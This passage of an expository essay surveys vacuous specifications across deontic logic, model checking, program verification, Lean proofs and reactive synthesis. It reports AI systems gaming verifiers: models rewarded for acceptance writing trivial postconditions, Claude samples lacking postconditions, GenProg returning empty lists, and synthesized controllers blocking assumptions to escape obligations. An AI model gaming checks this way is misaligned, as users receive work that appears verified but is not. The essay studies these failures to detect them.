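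It can then relax the constraints in a fixed order. One of Lewis's formal structures fits this well, a series of sets of ideal worlds, from strict to lenient, in which each set contains the stricter ones. Something is obligatory if it is true in every world of some nonempty set in the series. If the rule about the lift outranks the deadline, the strictest set is empty and the next contains the ramp and the long wait. Keeping out of the lift is then obligatory, and the robot takes the ramp because it is faster than waiting. If the deadline outranks the rule, the robot takes the lift.

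The designer has to choose this order in advance, without knowing how urgent a particular sample will be. Formal rules for falling back to a weaker standard can also demand too much. In *Deontic*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) finds this problem in Carmo and Jones's system of conditional obligation. If a student would ideally get an A but cannot, the system makes a C obligatory, even though a C was only somewhat desirable.

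## Specifications that hold vacuously

The hospital robot's safety check passed because there were no permitted acts that could fail it. Engineers get the same kind of pass when they verify hardware and software. Suppose a circuit shares one memory among several processors. Its specification, a formal statement of what it must do, is that it eventually grants every request. An engineer checks a model of the circuit and finds that the specification holds, but only because a mistake in the model keeps any request from reaching the circuit. With no requests, it is also true that the circuit fails after every request. The check is correct, but the engineer has learned nothing about how the circuit handles requests.

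### Programs without an outcome

Program specifications usually have a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of its output. A program is partially correct if its output meets the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition and the program halts. A program that loops forever is therefore partially correct for every specification. For example, it is a partially correct sorting program because it never returns an unsorted list.

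*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways in which any program can pass. Either no input meets the precondition, so the program has nothing to handle, or every possible output meets the postcondition, so no output can be wrong.

Total correctness adds the requirement that the program halts, which rules out the endless loop. Edsger Dijkstra built this requirement into a theory of programming in the 1970s. For a program S and a postcondition R, he defined the weakest precondition wp(S, R), which is true of exactly those starting states from which S is certain to halt in a state that meets R. One of his rules was

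wp(S, false) = false.

Dijkstra's law of the excluded miracle is the rule that no program can be certain to halt in a state that meets the condition "false". No state meets that condition, so a program that broke the rule would have to do something impossible.

A miracle would be a program that has no outcome but doesn't count as failing to halt. Because it has no outcomes, all of them would meet every postcondition, including 0 = 1. A theory can easily allow miracles. Suppose a program has two instructions, "if x is above 0, subtract 1" and "if x is below 0, add 1". When x is 0, neither applies, so the list of possible outcomes is empty. If a theory only requires every outcome on the list to be good, the program passes. Dijkstra instead treated the case where no instruction applies as a failure.

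In the 1980s several theorists, including Carroll Morgan, dropped the law because allowing miracles in intermediate steps simplified their rules for turning a specification into a program. Only a miracle meets a contradictory specification, and no computer can run a miracle. A designer may therefore follow the rules correctly for many steps and end up with something nobody can implement.

A program can also halt every time and still pass vacuously. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes how researchers gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving changes to them. The tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A full specification of sorting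 also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, so an empty list passes only when the input is empty.

### Replacing part of a specification

Hardware engineers often use a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model and either confirms the specification or returns a run that violates it. To find vacuous passes, they need a further test for the specifications it confirms. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the definition that most early work used, which came from researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa. A specification passes vacuously if it has a part that can be replaced with any other formula without making it fail.

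Nobody has to try every formula. If the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the most demanding replacement, which is either "true" or "false". For the memory circuit, the replacements give two stronger specifications:

| Original part | Replacement | Resulting specification |
|---|---|---|
| "a grant follows" | something impossible | no request ever arrives |
| "a request arrives" | something always true | the circuit keeps issuing grants forever |

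If the circuit meets either of these, it met the original vacuously. The IBM group called such a stronger specification a witness formula because its failure also provides a useful example. If "no request ever arrives" is false, the model checker returns a run in which a request arrives. The original specification holds in every run, so the circuit grants the request in this one, and the engineer can see a case where the specification holds non-vacuously.

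According to Gurfinkel and Chechik, the IBM researchers found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The researchers said these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure summarizes one company's experience and covers only first runs, when mistakes are most common.

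Other researchers have found many vacuity warnings uninformative. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a specification that a traffic light must eventually turn green whenever a car approaches. Many lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. They satisfy the specification vacuously, because the condition about the car makes no difference, but nothing is wrong with them. The specification isn't at fault either, because engineers may want to use it for lights that do respond to cars. If too many warnings are like this, designers start to ignore them all, so some tools report only certain kinds of vacuity.

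This does not flatly contradict IBM's experience. Ben-David and Kupferman note that the original definition already left some parts of a specification unchecked, because its authors thought replacing those parts gave uninteresting results.

Their own solution is to rank the warnings by how unlikely the behavior would be in a random run, where a coin toss decides at every step whether each signal is on or off. The probability that no request arrives in the first n steps is 1/2ⁿ, so the probability that none ever arrives is zero. The probability that grants keep coming forever is one. A system that never receives a request is therefore very unusual, and that warning goes to the top of the list, while the warning about regular grants goes to the bottom.

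Exact probabilities take a lot of computation, so Ben-David and Kupferman also offer a quick estimate that treats the parts of a specification as independent. The estimate can be badly wrong, as when it gives a probability of zero to "at every step, the signal is on or off", which is certain. They welcome this error because a specification with such a part is worth rechecking.

A different difficulty arises when part of a specification occurs more than once. Suppose a system can move to either of two next states, and the specification is "the alarm will certainly be on in the next state, or it will certainly be off". The alarm is off in both states, and nothing in the model distinguishes the states or what follows them. Any condition is then true in both or in neither, so the specification still holds whatever condition replaces "the alarm is on", and the pass is vacuous. If an engineer adds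 a green light to one of the two states, the specification fails when "the light is green" replaces "the alarm is on". The pass is then no longer vacuous, although nothing about the alarm has changed.

Gurfinkel and Chechik avoid this by requiring the replacement to work in every model with the same behavior, whatever extra labels the model has. The alarm specification then passes non-vacuously with or without the light. This requirement makes vacuity much harder to detect than an ordinary violation for some specifications, but not for those that only describe what must happen in all runs.

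Some vacuity can be detected from the specification alone, before any system exists. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, give the example "if the circuit is busy, a grant eventually follows, and if it is not busy, a grant eventually follows". This means only that grants keep coming, so "busy" could be replaced by any other condition without changing the meaning. They call a specification inherently vacuous if part of it can be replaced in this way, and prove that this is the case exactly when every system that meets the specification does so vacuously. The check is especially useful when engineers generate a system automatically from its specification, because there is no separate design that could reveal the mistake.

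### When a language model writes the specification

Language models can write programs together with specifications and proofs. A verifier accepts the result if it can establish that the program meets its specification for all inputs. But if the model also wrote the specification, the verifier cannot check whether that specification expresses what the user wanted.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced another team's method for producing Python programs by way of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples, which break down as follows:

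| Postcondition | Share of accepted samples |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| One that does not refer to a condition defined in the specification | 3.4% |
| One that does | 1.9% |

Without a postcondition, the verifier still checks a few things, such as whether the program halts, but not whether it solves the problem. Claude probably copied the form of the example in the prompt, which is a program without a postcondition followed by some test cases. Vempaty and colleagues find this explanation plausible but did not test it separately. Dafny assumes that the test cases succeed when it verifies the program, and checks them only when the program runs.

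They warn that a missing reference to the specification does not prove that a sample is vacuous, because a postcondition can state a real requirement directly. A postcondition that does refer to the specification may also refer to a condition that is always true. The 94.7% figure doesn't have this weakness, since those samples have no postcondition at all. Despite these figures, most of the programs probably worked, since about 93% of all samples passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but the verifier had not shown that they did.

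Vempaty and colleagues also have their own method, which rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified samples still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. But referring to the specification doesn't help if the specification is weak. In one of their illustrations, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. The verifier accepts a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

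The share of specifications with no postcondition depends heavily on the method used to write them. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes et al., 2026) examined 14,936 verified specifications for Java programs, written by two older tools and by language models with three sets of prompts. Overall, 22.7% had no postcondition. The share was about a third with two of the sets of prompts and 2.6% with the other. In another 5.6% of cases, the model had changed the code, so the verifier had checked a different program.

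Many of the specifications that do have a postcondition leave out most of what the program does. One of the Java programs swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. A model's verified specification required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, which would allow "a" to become "Q". Its precondition also excluded the plus sign, which the program handles correctly. When Misu and colleagues tested the specifications on known inputs and outputs, only 35.6% of the verified ones both accepted most correct results and rejected most wrong ones.

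### Weak and trivial specifications

A model rewarded only for satisfying the verifier learns to write trivial specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to Dafny programs. Rewarded for correct syntax and acceptance by the verifier, the models left out whatever was hard to prove and added postconditions such as "500 is at most 5000" and "−1.111 equals −1.111".

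Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The new precondition had to allow every input that the reference allowed, and the new postcondition had to imply the reference's postcondition for those inputs. A contradictory precondition fails the first test, unless the reference has one too. A contradictory postcondition would pass the second test, because it implies everything, but the verifier would reject any program that halts on an allowed input. For their largest model, the results were:

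| Reward | Accepted by the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and acceptance | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| The same, plus strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The first model looks better to anyone who counts only acceptances.

Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures of a smaller model. Only 4 were trivial specifications, while 60 were weak and 51 could not be proved by the verifier. In one weak specification, for a program that processed weather data, the model's precondition required two of the readings to be non-negative, whereas the reference set a limit for every reading. The model had already been trained with the reward for strength, so trivial specifications may be more common in models without such training.

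Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. They used four methods and five models to generate 13,716 programs with specifications and proofs, and examined 7,081 that the verifier accepted. They looked for impossible preconditions and for postconditions that every output meets, tested the specifications on known inputs and outputs, and compared them with references. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. The first check, for trivial specifications, flagged 104, or about 1.5%.

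The 42.3% figure isn't necessarily the share of good specifications. More than half of the flagged cases rest only on the verifier's failure to prove that a specification implied its reference or the reverse, which doesn't show that the two differ. But the input and output tests alone rejected 23.6%, far more than the check for triviality. One specification, for a program that should return the shortest of several lists, required the result to have the right length but not to be one of the lists. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

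Trivial specifications can distort a comparison between methods. With GPT-4o, 77.0% of the results from an adapted version of AutoVerus passed the verifier, compared with 73.4% for StarVerus. But 12.6% of the AutoVerus specifications had a postcondition that every output satisfies, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

### Contradictory assumptions in a mathematical proof

A mathematical theorem can be vacuous in the same way a program's specification can. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a theorem consists of assumptions and a goal. If the assumptions contradict each other, Lean will correctly accept a proof of any goal.

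Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, came across a vacuously true theorem while translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. It concerns the complex zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z). The reference work lists the zeros in the first quadrant, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive, in order of distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed a list of all these zeros in which the real part always increases.

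No such list exists, because its first entry would need the smallest real part of any zero, and there is no smallest. Zeros far from the origin come ever closer to the real axis, so their imaginary parts shrink towards zero. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero, so some zeros have real parts as close to zero as one likes. The theorem's assumptions are therefore contradictory, and its conclusion about the positions of the zeros follows vacuously.

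Language models compared the Lean version with the original and rated it faithful, and Lean accepted the proof. A review of the proof uncovered the contradiction and led Mei and Douglas to automate the search for similar cases. Their check replaces the goal with an opaque statement, one with no properties Lean can use, and reruns the proof. If Lean still accepts the proof, it never depended on the goal, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the assumptions. This resembles the model checkers' test, except that the part replaced is the whole conclusion.

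Unlike the model checkers' test, which examines a system, this one examines a particular proof. If someone proves the original goal from contradictory assumptions without using the contradiction, the proof stops working when the goal changes, so the check doesn't detect that the theorem is vacuous. One could instead search the assumptions directly for a contradiction, but no general procedure can always tell whether one exists.

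Mei and Douglas combine this check with a search for goals provable by trivial methods. On three outside collections of theorems, the two together flagged 39 statements, of which 21 were false alarms. Two of the collections contained no finished proofs, so only the search could run on them. The replacement check can find an error that language models miss, as in the Fresnel case, but that case inspired the check, and there is not yet much evidence of how often it finds others.

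Misu and colleagues guard against contradictions in another way. For each test, their system tries to prove both that the specification accepts a given result and that it rejects it. If the specification relies on helper functions whose conditions contradict each other, both proofs may succeed. The system counts the test only if exactly one proof succeeds.

### What each check catches

The specification for the earlier program, which should return the largest number in a list, might assume that the list is both empty and non-empty. Its postcondition might be trivial, such as "the result equals itself", or weak, such as "the result is at least as large as every number in the list", which allows the result 10 for the list 5, 3, 7.

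| Check | Contradictory assumptions | Trivial postcondition | Weak postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts the program | no | no | no |
| The postcondition refers to the specification | no | only if the reference is missing | no |
| The proof fails when the goal changes | if the proof uses the contradiction | no | no |
| The verifier cannot prove the precondition impossible | yes | no | no |
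| The verifier cannot prove the postcondition for every output | no | yes | no |
| The specification accepts valid inputs and rejects wrong outputs | yes | yes | if the right case is among the tests |
| The specification matches a reference | yes | yes | if the reference is strong enough |

The fourth and fifth checks can miss a defect if the verifier fails to find a proof. Tests on known inputs and outputs are less likely to miss one. Contradictory assumptions exclude every valid input, so testing any valid input exposes them. A trivial postcondition accepts every wrong output, so any of those will expose it. Exposing a weak postcondition requires a wrong output that it accepts. For the list 5, 3, 7, the answer 10 would reveal the weakness, but 3 would not.

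To measure how often tests miss such cases, Wang and colleagues altered specifications that matched their references. Their tests detected 334 of 415 weakened postconditions. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used tests from Codeforces, a programming contest site, including inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's solutions. These inputs exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. A language model acting as a judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

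Comparing a specification with a reference covers every input, but someone has to write the reference, and it can be defective. In 17 cases, Wang and colleagues found a trivial specification that matched its reference because the reference was trivial in the same way. They also reviewed 61 suspicious references and labelled 36 as probably defective. One, for a program that returns the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. The eleven accepted specifications that models had written for this program all included that requirement, and all failed the comparison. Ten of them matched after Wang and colleagues added the requirement to the reference.

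## Systems that make their own assumptions false

If a system can affect its surroundings, it may be able to meet its specification by making the specification's assumptions about those surroundings false. A robot can block a door, for example, and a circuit can hold up the processors that depend on it. A sorting program cannot do this because it has no effect on which lists it receives.

This can happen in reactive synthesis, where an engineer writes only a specification and a tool constructs the controller automatically. As Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, explain, a specification usually consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about how the controller responds to it. The tool looks for a controller that satisfies

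assumptions → guarantees

however the environment behaves. Engineers often can't do without assumptions. In one of Kress-Gazit and Torfah's examples, an arbiter must eventually grant every request for a shared resource, but may do so only while an outside signal permits access. If the signal stays off forever, no arbiter can succeed, so the engineer has to assume that it keeps coming back on. But the arrow is a material conditional, so a controller also satisfies the specification in every case where an assumption is false.

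### The coach and the missing grants

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, imagine a coach who promises the owners of a team that it will win a match, provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring one of the players in the last few minutes. Standard synthesis scores the four possible outcomes as follows:

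| | Injury | No injury |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 0 |
| Win | 1 | 1 |

Only a loss without an injury counts as a failure. The other three outcomes are equally good, so the tool has no incentive to choose a win without an injury over the other two.

The technical example is a system that receives requests and issues grants. The engineer assumes that requests keep coming forever, and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before sending another. The guarantee is that the system grants every request in the next step.

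If the system never grants anything, the environment has two options after its first request. It can wait forever, which makes the first assumption false because the requests stop. Or it can send another request without having received a grant, which makes the second assumption false. The system meets its specification either way.

The memory circuit passed vacuously because the engineer's model was wrong, and correcting the model would have prevented this. Here the problem can arise even when the model is accurate. The tool accepts any strategy that makes the conditional true, so it may select a system that ignores requests, even though the environment would have kept sending them if the system had granted them. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's choice also makes an antecedent false, but the agent isn't searching for a way to do that.

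Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesized system:

- **Be correct:** meet the guarantees whenever the environment meets the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy:** meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up:** if no strategy ensures the guarantees against every environment, still try to meet them.
- **Cooperate:** where possible, allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

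Standard synthesis achieves only the first. For example, a flight control system might assume that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, the system can serve none of them and still be correct, although it could have served most of them on time. It might not cope if all 101 planes signalled an emergency together, but that is unlikely, so it should still try.

### A stricter reading of the implication

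Synthesis from general temporal logic, the usual language for such specifications, can take time doubly exponential in the specification's length. Many engineers therefore use a restricted form called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), which needs only singly exponential time. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its winning condition as

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ),

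where GF p means that p is true infinitely often. Requirements that something eventually happens, or keeps happening, are liveness requirements. GR(1) specifications also include safety requirements, which forbid something from ever happening. A safety requirement fails at a definite moment. A liveness requirement never visibly fails, because the event may still be to come.

GR(1) tools treat the arrow as a strict implication. Roughly, this means that the system must not violate its guarantees before the environment violates its assumptions (Ehlers and Raman, 2014, *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*). The rule applies to safety requirements. It excludes the system that never issues a grant, because that system breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has done anything forbidden.

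The rule stops working if the engineer changes the guarantee from "grant every request in the next step" to "grant every request eventually". A system that never grants anything then breaks its guarantee, but not at any particular moment. The environment still has to stop sending requests or break the rule about waiting, so the system wins as before.

Real tools find such strategies. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tested slugs, a synthesis tool that uses strict implication, on a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so robots can change rows only in the middle column. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two. The robots can't share a cell.

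The first robot could sensibly wait until the second has passed through the middle, then go through. The strategy from slugs sometimes begins this way, but once the second robot has moved to the upper row, the first moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the first robot has no further obligations. If the second robot doesn't move at the start, the first parks in the middle passage instead.

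*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a door that never opens while a robot stands just inside it, although the specification assumes that the door will keep opening. The robot can therefore satisfy the specification by standing there forever. An engineer could fix this case by hand, changing the assumption to allow the door to stay closed while the robot is next to it. Ehlers and colleagues object that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that having to list them would defeat the purpose of automatic synthesis.

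### Systems that leave the assumptions possible

Another approach is to restrict the system instead of rewriting the assumptions. *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) defines two such restrictions. A controller is best-effort if it makes the assumptions impossible to satisfy only when every controller that meets the specification would have to do the same. It is assumption-preserving if it never makes them impossible to satisfy.

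Suppose the coach in the contract example lets the team fall hopelessly behind and then injures a player. This coach is best-effort, because by then injuring a player was the only way to keep the promise. Whether a coach is best-effort depends only on what the coach does from each situation onwards, not on how the team got into it. An assumption-preserving coach, by contrast, never injures anyone, and so has to keep the team from falling hopelessly behind.

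D'Ippolito and colleagues give a small example in which three controllers all meet the specification. The first always makes the assumption false. The second always lets the environment satisfy the assumption and then achieves its goals. The third can do either, and it counts as best-effort because, after its bad first move, no controller could satisfy both the assumption and the goals. A vacuity test might not flag the third controller, since some of its runs satisfy the specification as intended.

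Majumdar and colleagues add a similar restriction to GR(1) synthesis, requiring that after any finite sequence of moves, the environment still has some way to meet its liveness assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm finds the sensible strategy. Adding a clause to the specification cannot achieve the same effect, because a specification only separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. If the second robot never moves, the run can look the same whether the first robot would have blocked an attempt to pass or allowed it.

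The restriction adds little computation. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm and the earlier one by Ehlers and colleagues for cooperative robots both have the same asymptotic complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, even when they could.

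But a suitable controller may not exist. If the coach's team isn't good enough to be sure of winning, only someone prepared to injure a player can keep the contract. The restriction is also fairly weak, because it requires only that the environment have some way to meet its assumptions, however inconvenient.

### Assumptions that the system cannot break

An engineer can also require that the environment be able to meet its assumptions whatever the system does. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) add assumptions to specifications that no system could otherwise meet, and require the added assumptions to satisfy this condition. D'Ippolito and colleagues require the condition to hold from every state of the environment, and prove that every controller that meets the specification is then assumption-preserving.

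Their main example is a factory where a robot arm moves products between trays and tools. The specification assumes that raw products keep arriving. The model stays finite because each finished product returns to the input tray as a new raw one. A robot that does nothing therefore cuts off its own supply, which makes the assumption false and so satisfies the specification. D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest assuming instead that whenever the robot finishes a product, a raw one eventually arrives. If the robot does nothing, this assumption is vacuously true, so the robot must still meet its guarantees, and it fails to.

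A tool can check the condition by replacing the system's goals with something impossible and testing whether the system still has a winning strategy. If it does, it must be winning by making an assumption false. Engineers call a specification that allows this "non-well-separated". In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert tested 79 specifications and found that the problem was common. Their tools also identify a minimal set of assumptions that causes it. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language and its tools, includes the same analysis.

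Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. It rules out the example with requests and grants, because the environment can't keep sending requests to a system that never grants them. Yet a system that grants every request at once would satisfy all the assumptions and the guarantee. The condition also rules out the maze, even though there is a sensible strategy for it.

Meeting the condition doesn't make an assumption good either. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a system must eventually grant every request, but may not issue a grant immediately after a cancel signal or another grant. No system can do this if the environment cancels at every step. Assuming that the environment never cancels solves the problem, and the system can't make this assumption false, but the resulting system would ignore the cancel signal. Assuming that the cancel signal is off infinitely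 often restricts the environment even when there are no requests. A narrower assumption is that the signal is off at some point after each request. This works only if that point comes later than the request, since a pause in the same step can be too early to help. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that it is hard to define which assumption is weakest or most desirable.

### Rewarding guarantees after an assumption fails

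The scores themselves can change too. Bloem and colleagues discuss two alternatives, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

| Outcome | Extra reward for guarantees | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Win, no injury | 2 | 1 |
| Win, injury | 2 | 0.75 |
| Loss, no injury | 0 | 0.25 |
| Loss, injury | 1 | 0 |

The middle column addresses laziness, since a coach whose player gets hurt by accident still has a reason to win. It doesn't prevent sabotage, because when the coach can't be sure of winning, playing fair scores 0 at worst and injuring a player scores 1 at worst. A tool that plans for the worst case would still injure the player. With the cooperative scores, an injury no longer improves the worst case. But a win with an injury still scores higher than a loss without one, so a coach who could win only by injuring someone would have a reason to do it.

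*Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, by Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, takes a more graded approach. For each number of broken assumptions, it sets a minimum number of guarantees that the system must still meet. If that minimum falls as more assumptions fail, the system can still reduce its obligations by breaking one itself. Other work deals with failures during operation. For example, *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair robot controllers after the environment violates an assumption.

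Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches in 2014 and found that none met all four goals. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) reports that the obvious way to combine the repairs, making a system both robust and unable to block the assumptions, takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

They propose a method that needs less computation and illustrate it with a vacuum cleaning robot. The robot must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. Before it starts, a tool computes a strategy for each possible set of working doors. Under each strategy, the robot visits as many rooms as possible and never permanently blocks a door. Three doors require 8 strategies, and ten require 1,024. While running, the robot estimates how likely each door is to keep opening. It can't be certain, because a door that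 has been closed for a long time may still open. At each step it picks a strategy at random, with probabilities based on these estimates.

Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot eventually settles on the best strategy for the doors that keep opening. In their experiments, this took at most a few hundred steps. The proof assumes that the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening, unless it blocks them, and that the time between openings has an upper limit. It therefore doesn't cover someone who watches the robot and times the doors to keep it out.

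### Auditing the controller

An engineer can also inspect the controller the tool produces. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) built a system that synthesizes robot controllers and then searches each one for deadlocks, violations of the rules for starting actions and receiving their results, and traps from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. They tested it on a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter.

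One way of writing the specifications assumed that actions would have fair outcomes when the robot retried them. When the controller also tracked actions it had yet to complete, some of the resulting strategies met their formal specifications but entered cycles from which the goal was unreachable. Another formulation, without this tracking, was the only one to produce usable controllers within the computing budget in all six comparisons under both encodings of the robot's actions.

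Conner and colleagues' software does not build a controller if the audit confirms a defect, but it only issues a warning if the specification is not well-separated. The audit checks whether the robot can still reach its own goal, so passing it doesn't establish that the environment can still meet the assumptions made about it.
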